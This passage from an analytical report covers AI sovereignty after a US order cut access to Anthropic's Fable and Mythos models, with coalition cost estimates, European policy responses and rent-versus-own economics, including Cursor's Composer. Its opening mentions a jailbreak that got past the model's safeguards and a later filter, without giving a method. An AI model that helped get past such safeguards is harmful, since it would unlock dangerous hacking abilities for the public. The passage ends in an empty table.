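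The administration's wider worry is harder to dismiss. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so only the safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking abilities. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same kind of threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, it matters little that weaker models could repeat Amazon's demonstration, because the demonstration was important as a sign that the safeguards could fail.

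Later events don't fit well with the view that the administration objected to having so powerful a model behind breakable safeguards, because it would have had much the same reason to object on 1 July. The new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it can't guarantee that nobody will find another way in.

Washington may also have had a reason that neither side discussed in public. Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this suspicion when they discussed the jailbreak.

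### When only some people may use a model

Glasswing was already a form of managed access. The case for it is strongest with a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Defenders who get the model first can repair flaws before attackers learn of them. In April Anthropic expected similar models to be widely available within 18 months, so the restriction could only give defenders a temporary head start.

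Glasswing's partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and when one of them repairs a widely used program, its foreign customers get the repair too. But nobody in the programme is likely to check software that only a Belgian hospital or the Canadian tax authority uses. Those institutions may face attackers with a comparable model before they have one themselves.

Limiting access to a list of trusted users can also fail. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted Mythos model. American officials later complained that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. These problems are a security argument for a shorter list, which would exclude more allies.

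In June, the government became involved in deciding who could use new models. OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a "short-term step". An executive order of 2 June had already set up a scheme under which developers offer their strongest models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The scheme is formally voluntary, but after what happened to Anthropic, few companies are likely to feel they can refuse.

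The order made a planned delay less predictable for allies. Organisations outside Glasswing had already gone two months without Mythos when it came, but until then Anthropic could tell them who was choosing and why. After 26 June a European agency had to be both on Anthropic's list and acceptable to Washington, and the first hundred or so institutions to regain access were all American. European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on these decisions. Britain received no special treatment, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

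The restrictions don't cover comparable models from elsewhere. Isaac Harris, director of the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how Washington would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of course undermine international work on AI safety.

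### What foreign politicians said

On his way to a G7 summit in France on 14 June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that Canada and others would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Carney, who ran the central banks of Canada and then Britain, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, as The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported. He was objecting to reliance on too few models, which a country could reduce by signing contracts with several suppliers, without training its own.

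Three European politicians, none of them speaking for a government, responded to the cutoff. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a "kill-switch" over essential technologies and was willing to use it. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member, said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models or would face "digital colonization". Al Carns, a British Labour MP and former armed forces minister, wrote that a foreign government had switched off the world's most advanced model while British hospitals were piloting it. He wanted Britain to develop its own.

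President Macron promoted joint AI work between France and India at an event in Nice that Sunday. He said the two countries agreed on what reliable and open AI should look like. His response was the mildest, calling for a partnership while Carns and Groothuis wanted home-grown models.

The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, went furthest, and only he had something to announce. On 16 June he said that France must not "depend on the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off its access to AI, as Modern Ghana's *French spies break with data-analysis giant Palantir* reported.

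### Did anyone change course?

Lecornu announced that France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace software from the American company Palantir with a product from ChapsVision, a French firm. The package also included €655 million for AI up to 2030 and an assistant for state employees built on models from Mistral, France's leading AI developer. According to Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*, the stated trigger was the American order. On its face, this fits the idea that denying access creates demand for substitutes.

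But most of the process behind the spy agency's decision predated the order. Kurrant's *After The Fable 5 Cutoff, DGSI Drops Palantir For France's ChapsVision* reports that, according to the French government, the procurement was already under way when the DGSI renewed Palantir's contract in December 2025, and that ChapsVision had won an earlier part of the same programme in 2024. The renewed contract remains in force and the change will probably take several years, according to Landauro's Reuters report, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*.

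The switch is also poor evidence about AI models in particular, because Palantir supplies the DGSI with data-analysis tools, a different product from Fable. According to a summary of Le Monde's reporting by GoArgula AI News (2026), Palantir argues that nobody could turn its system off remotely, because it runs on a closed network under French control. If that is right, this contract didn't carry the risk that the order exposed.

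The €655 million is more relevant, since some of it may pay for models. But Lecornu announced it only four days after the order, and governments rarely draw up a budget running to 2030 that quickly. He was probably giving a new reason for plans that at least partly existed already. The money comes to about €145 million a year, less than the price of training a single leading system. It could pay for a good deal of useful adaptation and many subscriptions to Mistral, but not for a replacement for Mythos.

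India's and South Korea's programmes also began before the order. South Korea discussed extra support for a top-tier model in August, after the order, which fits the claim better, but the contest to build such a model was already under way. Companies may have moved faster than governments. A security executive told The Verge that American firms were rushing to sign backup contracts for open-weight models from abroad.

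The CNAS index of sovereign AI projects can't show whether the order led to new projects, because its data end in June 2026. The index lists 41 new projects in the first half of 2026, but at most 18 of those 181 days came after the order, so nearly all of the projects must have been planned before it.

### How much the case proves

The June episode is good evidence that denying access makes people want substitutes. Politicians in several countries drew this lesson within days, with no obvious coordination, and Lecornu thought it would persuade the public of the case for buying French. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) described a worldwide rush towards sovereign AI as early as 16 June.

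The episode is much weaker evidence that denial makes governments build anything they would not have built otherwise. Good evidence would be a budget or contract approved after 12 June that had the order as its stated reason and paid for something absent from earlier plans. The order was the stated reason for the French package, but at least the spy agency's software was already in earlier plans.

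Users also lost fairly little. Fable had been public for only three days when access was cut, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. Anthropic's other models and those of its American competitors stayed available throughout the 18 days, so nobody needed a national model as a replacement. The easiest substitute was Anthropic's slightly weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

A longer cut-off, or one covering every American model, would be a much harder test. China's response to the chip controls suggests that lasting denial can push a country to build substitutes, but China has the engineers and the market to make that worthwhile, and most of the countries affected in June lack them. Semafor's *France’s spy agency drops Palantir* warns that European alternatives are inferior and that buying only European would leave the continent behind in defence and cybersecurity. A government that resents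 its dependence may still decide that the substitute is worse. It may prefer a firm guarantee of access, or argue for years about a European frontier laboratory before paying for one.

However, the threat remains, because Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement. OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that Anthropic was not a special case. Governments that plan five or ten years ahead will care more about Washington's power to restrict access again than about one short interruption, so the effect on spending could be larger than the first months suggest. The CNAS figures for the second half of 2026 would be a first check, especially the number of models trained from scratch, although work on some of those models will have started well before June.

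## Can a middle power afford a frontier model, and is it worth the price?

Within days of the American order of June 2026, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank in Washington, estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that a group of allied democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build their own frontier laboratory. He doesn't expect anyone to pay it. He writes that some readers will take the essay as a plan and others as proof that no such plan could work.

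### What $500 billion would buy

| Item in Leicht's estimate | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, installed in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies outside the US | $25 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Power plants and grid improvements | $10 billion |
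| Energy | $3 billion |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Sum of the items | $486–511 billion |

More than half of the money would go on chips in the class of Blackwell, a recent Nvidia generation. Three million of them is roughly what one big American laboratory has already scheduled. Such a laboratory also has to serve a huge number of customers. The project at first would not, but Leicht expects heavier research to use up much of the compute this saves. He dismisses the few million dollars often quoted for a Chinese model because that sum covers only the final training run. A laboratory needs far more compute for experiments, post-training and coding agents, which are programs that write software with little supervision and speed up its own research.

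The chips would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts, more than twice the AI capacity that all of Europe is expected to have at the end of 2026. By then, two American sites with a combined 2.4 gigawatts will have more capacity than the whole continent, according to an EU blueprint summarised in Adevărul's *Europa vrea să recupereze decalajul față de SUA și China* (2026).

The staff budget covers seven founders on packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars each, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others. Most would have to come from American laboratories because they would bring those laboratories' methods with them, which Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". His figures are rough, and although he budgets $10 billion for the senior researchers, the salaries he gives for them add up to between $3 billion and $5 billion. The $80 billion for politics, which he admits is effectively a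 package of bribes, would pay for cheaper electricity, grants to regions that host data centres and compensation for people who lose out.

A coalition could afford the project. Leicht thinks the most likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia, whose combined output is roughly $25 trillion a year. The project would cost them about 0.5% of that, whereas Canada alone would have to spend more than 5% of its annual output. Leicht compares the sum with Germany's special debt packages. Germany's 2025 infrastructure fund is worth €500 billion, but it spreads the spending over twelve years and needed approval from only one country's parliament.

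He warns that his numbers "might be off by a lot" and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude. In *Where is Europe’s AI boom?*, the columnist Soumaya Keynes mentions a figure of roughly €800 billion over three years, about two and a half times his estimate per year. She doesn't recommend spending it, and compares the idea to her own dreams, as a slow weekend runner, of becoming an Olympic sprinter.

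Money alone may not be enough. Meta's AI laboratory is struggling despite the company's wealth, and Elon Musk's xAI has rented out computing capacity to Anthropic. A coalition would also need American permission to buy the chips. Leicht suggests that the members could threaten to respond to a halt in sales by withholding things that American chip production depends on, above all the Dutch company ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. He considers this highly risky because it would stake the members' best bargaining assets on one project. Washington could also tempt a single member to leave by offering it data centres and guaranteed access. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join at all.

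The coalition would have to keep spending after the first $500 billion. If things went well, the laboratory might have a frontier model within two years of launching, but that model "helps for about three months" before competitors move ahead. American developers pay for the next model partly out of sales. The coalition would have to find customers, perhaps by pushing its own companies to buy, and subsidise the laboratory until it did. In return, the governments would own a company that could be worth a great deal.

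### What Europe is paying for instead

On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), called it historic. It costs about 1/400 as much as the project in Leicht's essay.

French officials expect the first phase to bring together more than €1 billion in resources, not all of it in cash, Libnanews reported. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group. The seven governments are also considering whether to reserve 100 million GPU-hours a year on public machines. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running continuously.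 The coalition in the thought experiment would have about 260 times as many chips.

For research, though, 100 million hours is generous. The Korean company SK Telecom used at most 2.7 million chip-hours to train its first entry in the national contest. If the chips were comparable and enough of them were in one place, EFAI could do more than 35 such training runs a year. The governments haven't said which machines they would provide.

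EFAI's founders want to study new learning methods, simulation, tools for science and "world models", which predict how a physical scene will change after an action. They aren't trying to copy today's frontier models. They want research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from a product for most investors. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the next breakthroughs should be made in Europe as well as used there, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. A public consortium will own the laboratory, which is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. The founders favour open science but have not yet said on what terms they would release any models.

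Leicht regards attempts to find a new kind of AI as long shots, because an American laboratory with more compute would probably get there first. He may well be right about the odds, but a long shot can be worth €1 billion without being worth $500 billion, and some of the research would be useful even if it never led to a new kind of AI. However, EFAI can't help a government that loses access to American models next year.

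France, Germany and the European Commission had earlier planned a "European Frontier AI Initiative" for the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. It is unclear whether EFAI is the same plan under a new name, but its name does not include the word "frontier", which may mean the ambition has shrunk.

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are closer to the scale that frontier training requires. In February 2025 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, each with about 100,000 of the newest chips, according to heise online's *EU plans AI gigafactories*. She compared the scheme to CERN, the European physics laboratory, and said scientists and companies could use it to develop "the most advanced very large models" (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative*, 2025). Ten months later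 the formal competition to build the gigafactories still had not opened. The Commission hoped to open it in early 2026, and the European Investment Bank was agreeing to advise would-be builders on their plans, according to ERA Portal Austria (2025).

The four gigafactories together would have 400,000 chips, or 13% of the three million. At the price per installed chip in Leicht's estimate, they would cost $37–40 billion. The EU's fund would cover about three-fifths of that, and private partners would have to supply the rest. Many users would share the machines, so one developer could do a serious training run on a single site only if the others waited.

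The fund is part of a larger plan to raise €200 billion for AI. Much of that money is repackaged and spread over years, according to Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*, whereas American technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025 alone, largely on AI infrastructure. The European money is also hard for outsiders to track, and *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026) has a section on the difficulty of analysing the data on it.

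### When does building pay?

A home-built frontier model works partly as insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Building pays if:

(chance of losing access × loss this would cause) + value of controlling a model > extra cost of building

The loss here means only the damage that a country's own frontier model would prevent. If the country could switch to a slightly weaker model, the loss is the difference between the two models. The value of control includes privacy, bargaining power, savings on subscriptions and the worth of the laboratory.

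The numbers in the next table are illustrative. They assume that building costs an extra $500 billion, that control is worth $100 billion and that the chance of losing access is 20%. Only the size of the loss changes.

| Illustrative case | Loss if access ends | 20% of the loss, plus $100 billion | Does building pay? | Chance of losing access needed to make it pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short interruption, other good models available | $50 billion | $110 billion | No | No chance is high enough |
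| Lasting cut-off, downloadable models close behind | $500 billion | $200 billion | No | Above 80% |
| Lasting cut-off, nothing comparable available | $5,000 billion | $1,100 billion | Yes | Above 8% |

Doubling or halving the 20% changes none of these answers. They depend on the size of the loss, which depends on how much better the frontier model is than the best model that nobody can take away. The $5 trillion in the last row is a fifth of the coalition's annual output, or 4% a year for five years, so the frontier model would have to matter a great deal.

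The project could also fail. With even odds of success, the expected benefit in the last row falls to $550 billion, barely more than the cost. With a one-in-three chance, it falls to $367 billion, less than the cost. Failure is most likely when the model would be most useful, because an American government hostile enough to cut off its allies' access to models would probably block chip sales to them as well. During the first two years, the country would have no frontier model to fall back on.

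Those who want Europe to build usually expect something like the last row. Leicht asks readers to suppose that the best systems give their owners a decisive economic and military lead. Followers would then struggle to stay close, since they couldn't distil or even observe models that Washington kept for itself and a few favoured buyers. A leading laboratory could also use its best model to build the next one. Silicon Continent's *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe* similarly argues that better models bring in more revenue and speed up research, so the leaders pull away. But it also points out that Google sells millions of chips to Anthropic instead of keeping them for its own laboratory, which suggests that Google expects slower progress than Anthropic does. If progress did slow, others would find it easier to catch up.

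The urgent case also depends on several assumptions all being true. Frederike makes this objection in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, which responds to a fictional scenario in which Europe ends up powerless because it did too little about AI. If a conclusion needs five independent assumptions and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is only about a third.

Leicht thinks that building a fast follower, the cheaper option, makes little sense either. If Washington blocks access to frontier models, a follower can't see what it is supposed to match. If Washington doesn't, importing models is cheaper. He accepts that followers have other advantages, such as weakening American bargaining power and letting companies train a model further on secret data. But the only real cut-off so far fits neither of his two cases. In June, customers lost one company's two newest models for 18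 days and kept everything else. A follower would be useful in an interruption like that, provided it cost a small fraction of $500 billion, and so would a downloaded model that someone else had trained.

### Can a weaker model be enough?

Switzerland offers a small test. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a fully open model whose largest version has 70 billion weights. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it for confidential translations, and CNAS reports that it produced better results than Meta's Llama Scout.

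If the documents can't leave the canton's own computers, Ticino can't use a better model on an American company's servers for this job. Translation also needs only a fixed level of skill, so a model below the frontier can be enough.

The case is much weaker evidence on whether Switzerland needed to train the model itself. Llama Scout dates from April 2025, and stronger downloadable models have appeared since. A better test would adapt one of those to the same documents and compare the results with those of Apertus. If that model did better, Ticino needed its own computers and some skilled staff but not a Swiss model, at least for translation. Apertus would still have the advantage that anyone can inspect its training data, which may matter more to a government than a slightly better translation.

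In *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz finds that using anything but a frontier model for his most demanding tasks would waste his time. Adapting a weaker model takes time and costly expertise, which can cancel out the savings. He agrees that much repetitive work can move to weaker models, but frontier models often make that move possible by writing the training examples and grading the results. A country that lost access to frontier models could therefore keep its weaker models running but might struggle to make new ones for other jobs.

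Many countries may want frontier models for only a few special purposes, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. Cyber defence is probably the clearest of these, because defenders need a model that can match the attacker's.

### What should Europe do?

In February 2025 von der Leyen said that leadership in AI was "still up for grabs" (PYMNTS, *AI Summit*). By September 2026 she was telling the European Parliament that Europe didn't have to develop frontier technology to get the most out of it. POLITICO described this change in an October 2026 report on Europe's retreat from the frontier (carried in Armenian by mitk.am and summarised in Russian by Interfax, *Politico пишет, что Европа отказывается от создания передовых моделей ИИ*).

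Her case for putting adoption first starts with how few European companies use AI. At the end of 2025 only 20% did, and only 17% of small companies. According to mitk.am, companies that had considered AI and decided against it mostly cited a lack of expertise. A European frontier model would not give them that expertise. Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's adviser on industrial AI, wants Europe to build on its existing strengths, such as engineering skill and good industrial data. His blueprint, delivered on 30 November, makes ten proposals for fields such as health care, farming and robotics, according to IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026). The Brussels think tank Bruegel also argues that Europe can protect its autonomy without champions at the frontier, and warns that a "buy European" rule would damage competition.

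As the table above shows, the more hospitals and factories depend on foreign models, the more Europe loses if access ends. The blueprint's goal of raising Europe's share of the world's compute from about 5% to 15% would help only if Europe also had good models to run on it. Von der Leyen takes the risk of dependence seriously. At the summit where EFAI began, she said that the United States and China had both restricted access to leading technology and that Europe should invest where dependence was most dangerous, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, denies that the Commission has given up on frontier AI and says the main obstacle is a shortage of compute.

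Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, fears that a Europe without its own models would depend on foreign suppliers while the profits went abroad. He has an interest in saying so, but a European champion does have advantages. It keeps skilled engineers in Europe, would remain available if American models did not, and covers part of its costs through sales. Mistral says that its newest model, Large 4, has significantly narrowed the gap with the world's best while using far less compute than its competitors. But Christian Kroll, the founder of the Berlin search engine Ecosia, said he was dropping Mistral because of its performance and its non-European investors, and switching to open models, some of them Chinese. In December Mistral and ASML agreed to develop more European computing capacity, which would address the shortage that Virkkunen describes.

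A coalition could raise far more money than Mistral and would be harder for Washington to pressure than a single country. A memo from Uppsala University (2026) proposes that a few countries start by pooling compute, energy, talent and data, share the costs and decisions, and admit others later. But there may not be time, because even the $500 billion crash programme would need about two years, and an EU envoy said on 30 November that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026).

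There is also little sign of political will. When EU leaders discussed AI at a summit in Dublin in November, Latvia's prime minister said on arrival that there were much more important things, and the conversation soon turned to Ukraine, according to Antena 3's *Politico*. Leicht, whom Reed introduces in a podcast interview as someone who wants middle powers to build, concludes in his essay that "in the real world, none of this will happen". He has also argued for buying instead of building, and in *Import Imperatives* he warns against concluding that taking frontier AI seriously means building one's own.

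A middle power that wants to buy frontier AI safely has to bargain for access. In *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, the investor Judith Dada wants middle powers to combine what American AI companies need, such as Dutch chip-making machines, South Korean memory chips and Canadian energy. Europe would also invite American companies to build data centres there in return for firm agreements on access. She supports European attempts at a frontier model too, but thinks they will take years and may fail. Her approach could give Europeans the best models immediately, for far less than $500 billion, but it depends on America keeping its word, and few governments felt sure of that after June. Stanford FSI notes that without trust, an assurance matters less than the leverage behind it.

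Cristina Caffarra, an economist who leads the EuroStack campaign for European-made technology, rejects the bargain altogether. In a heated reply to an article in *Foreign Policy*, EuroStack accused the bargain's supporters of accepting the status of "tech vassal and colony" in exchange for access to "totemic" AI models. She has a point, because American data centres would stay in Europe for decades, while Washington could withdraw access to the models overnight with a letter. Her objection is weaker against a deal that leaves Europe able to threaten to withhold ASML's machines, and refusing every deal would leave Europe without a frontier model for years.

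An article in Lawfare suggests that Europe prepare to build a frontier model without building one yet, which it calls "AI latency". Europe would work with open-weight models, share compute and data, keep people with the right skills, and decide in advance what kind of disruption should trigger a rapid effort to build a replacement. This would cost far less than a permanent frontier laboratory and would make an interruption like the one in June easier to bear. But it could not produce a frontier model quickly, because that would take three million chips, which Europe could not order once the supplier had stopped selling them.

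## Why do companies train or adapt models instead of renting them?

A company that does not want to build a frontier laboratory may still want a model it controls. Renting is simpler, because the company only has to send text to a supplier's model over the internet and pay by the token, a fragment of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. The usual alternative is to download an open-weight model, train it further on the company's own material and run it on machines the company owns or hires.

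### Reasons to stop renting

The most obvious reason is price. In July 2026, a million tokens of output from Anthropic's Fable cost $50, according to Fortune (2026). The same amount cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), and about $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Token prices can understate the cost of finished work, because a weaker model may need several attempts or an employee to correct it. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to GLM and Moonshot's Kimi. His figure is more useful because it covers the whole AI bill, but it's his own claim and doesn't show whether the work got worse.

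The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies adopt Chinese models. They found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. The committees want Washington to support an American alternative, so they have some reason to stress how attractive the Chinese models are. But Coinbase's experience supports their finding on cost.

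Another reason is to keep data confidential, since a company that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send its records to a supplier. In Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, a columnist whose firm runs online shops in Asia for consumer brands describes training Qwen and Kimi on 15 years of its sales data. He also complains that with American models, "Every efficiency gain would have been partly captured upstream", meaning the supplier would have taken a share of whatever the firm saved.

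Companies that rent a model also have to switch when the supplier retires it. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 for business customers on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, and any versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working the same day. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) calculates that customers who move from GPT-5 mini to the recommended replacement will pay four times the old price for input and 2.5 times the old price for output. From 1 December, Google instead sends requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones, so a customer's software keeps working but its answers and costs may change, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A company that downloads a model can keep using the version it has spent months testing, because no supplier can retire it.

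Finally, a supplier may start competing with its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models to the makers of coding tools, but they also sell their own tools, Codex and Claude Code. In 2025 Anthropic cut off one rival toolmaker, Windsurf, when OpenAI was reportedly in talks to buy it, according to KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases*. Windsurf later built a coding model on top of one from the Chinese company Zhipu. The cut-off may have encouraged this, but the analysts KrASIA cites attribute the wider move to Chinese models to their performance and price.

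### When does owning pay?

On cost alone, owning beats renting if:

monthly tokens × rental price > fixed monthly cost + (monthly tokens × running cost per token)

The break-even volume is therefore the fixed cost divided by the gap between the rental price and the running cost per token.

OpenAI's list prices on 1 December 2026 were $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, $1 and $5 for GPT-6.1 Terra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna. A company that sends three tokens for every one it gets back pays an average of $4 per million tokens for Sol, $2 for Terra and $0.20 for Luna.

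The costs of owning are harder to estimate, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the company buys one server with eight chips. At the price per installed chip in Leicht's estimate for an allied frontier laboratory, the server costs about $770,000, or $16,000 a month over four years. Two engineers cost another $34,000 a month, bringing the fixed cost to $50,000 a month. Electricity and upkeep add $0.05 per million tokens. The example also assumes that the server can handle 40 billion tokens a month and that the downloaded model does the job as well as the rented one.

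| Tokens a month | Share of the server's capacity | Owning | Renting Sol | Renting Terra | Renting Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 100% | $52,000 | $160,000 | $80,000 | $8,000 |
| 20 billion | 50% | $51,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| 10 billion | 25% | $50,500 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

Compared with renting Terra, the company breaks even at about 26 billion tokens a month, or 64% of its server's capacity. At full capacity, it saves $28,000 a month. At a quarter of capacity, owning costs two and a half times as much as renting, because the server and the engineers cost the same however much they are used. Use can easily fall that low, since a server that is busy for a 40-hour working week and idle the rest of the time runs at 24% of capacity.

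Owning is never cheaper than renting Luna on these assumptions. Even on a full server, the hardware alone costs $0.40 per million tokens, twice Luna's price, so adding more servers wouldn't help. The comparison with Sol understates the cost of owning. A downloaded model good enough to replace Sol would probably be larger and slower than one that replaces Terra, so the same server would handle fewer tokens.

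Tuning costs or a fall in rental prices could easily reverse the result for Terra. If the company spends $300,000 a year on tuning, its break-even point rises to 38 billion tokens a month, which is almost the server's full capacity. Rental prices can also fall after the company has bought its hardware. The Chinese developer MiniMax claims a 70% cost reduction from its latest update, according to PYMNTS. If Terra became 70% cheaper, the company would need six servers running at almost full capacity to break even, with the same two engineers maintaining them. It could download a more efficient model to keep up, but it would then have to test and tune that one too.

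Companies can avoid idle servers by paying a hosting firm to run an open-weight model for them, because the host shares its machines among many customers. If the host drops the model or raises its prices, the customer can take the same weights to another host. Hosting makes buying hardware harder to justify on cost, though a company with very sensitive data may still want its own.

### The Cursor case

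Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI, made by the San Francisco company Anysphere. Programmers can choose between models from several suppliers and Cursor's own model, Composer. When Anysphere launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't mention that the model was built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot employees with the discovery, whereas the House committees credit an independent developer. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". Moonshot seemed pleased. Its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor used Kimi under a commercial partnership through a hosting company, Fireworks.

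*Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how Cursor adapted Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The team first continued the model's pre-training on a large collection of text that was mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts realistic tasks many times and the training makes successful approaches more likely. The model made these attempts in copies of the Cursor program, with the same tools it would use for customers' requests.

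Cursor seems to have added some real ability to Composer 2 through reinforcement learning. During training, the model's average score improved, and so did the best of its several attempts at a problem. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, but if that were all it did here, only the average would have risen.

Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and 61.7 and 73.7 on two public coding tests. The researchers say these results are comparable to those of state-of-the-art systems, and that Composer 2 costs less to serve than those systems' list prices. CursorBench uses tasks from Cursor's own engineers, which typically required changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the most common public tests. That makes it a good guide to whether Composer suits Cursor's customers, but weak evidence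 in a dispute with a competitor, who can't easily check the scores.

Cursor employee Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training came from the base model. According to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), Cursor released Composer 2.5 on the same base in May and used 85% of the total compute for its own training. Cursor may still have needed Kimi, though, because all of the later training built on Moonshot's weights.

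SpaceX bought Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August. SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February and wanted a coding product to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. By June it was already training a model with Cursor, according to Fortune (2026).

Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would give it no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI broke those terms by using OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. OpenAI's contract also gave it only a limited time to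 cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI could also have had a commercial motive. *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), from the research firm IDC, argued that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a competitive weapon.

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of its user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised to keep adding computing capacity for its own models in Cursor, and programmers could still have connected Cursor to OpenAI through their own accounts.

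OpenAI never cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reported. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement covering OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, its most advanced model. By then SpaceX had changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. The deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but neither company gave details. OpenAI didn't explain why it had changed its mind, but TechCrunch guessed that it wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing.

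Cursor released Composer months before OpenAI's notice, so the model can't have been a response to it. Composer probably made the notice less frightening, as did Anthropic's models, but Truell's 5% figure doesn't show which mattered more. SpaceX still made a new agreement to keep OpenAI's models, which suggests it didn't regard Composer, Grok and Claude together as a full substitute.

Building on Kimi also exposed Cursor to geopolitical risk. Cursor told the House committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models for that reason, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. As part of SpaceX, it may now be able to use a Grok model as its base instead, an option few other companies in its position would have.

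### What other companies have built

The House investigation also produced unusually detailed information on two companies that don't sell AI, the rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. For both, the table uses Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), along with the accounts of Coinbase and the online-shop firm above. PYMNTS describes the work at Ramp, which makes software for company spending, and at the accounting firm EY.

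| Company | What the model does | Base model | Reported scale or result |
|---|---|---|---|
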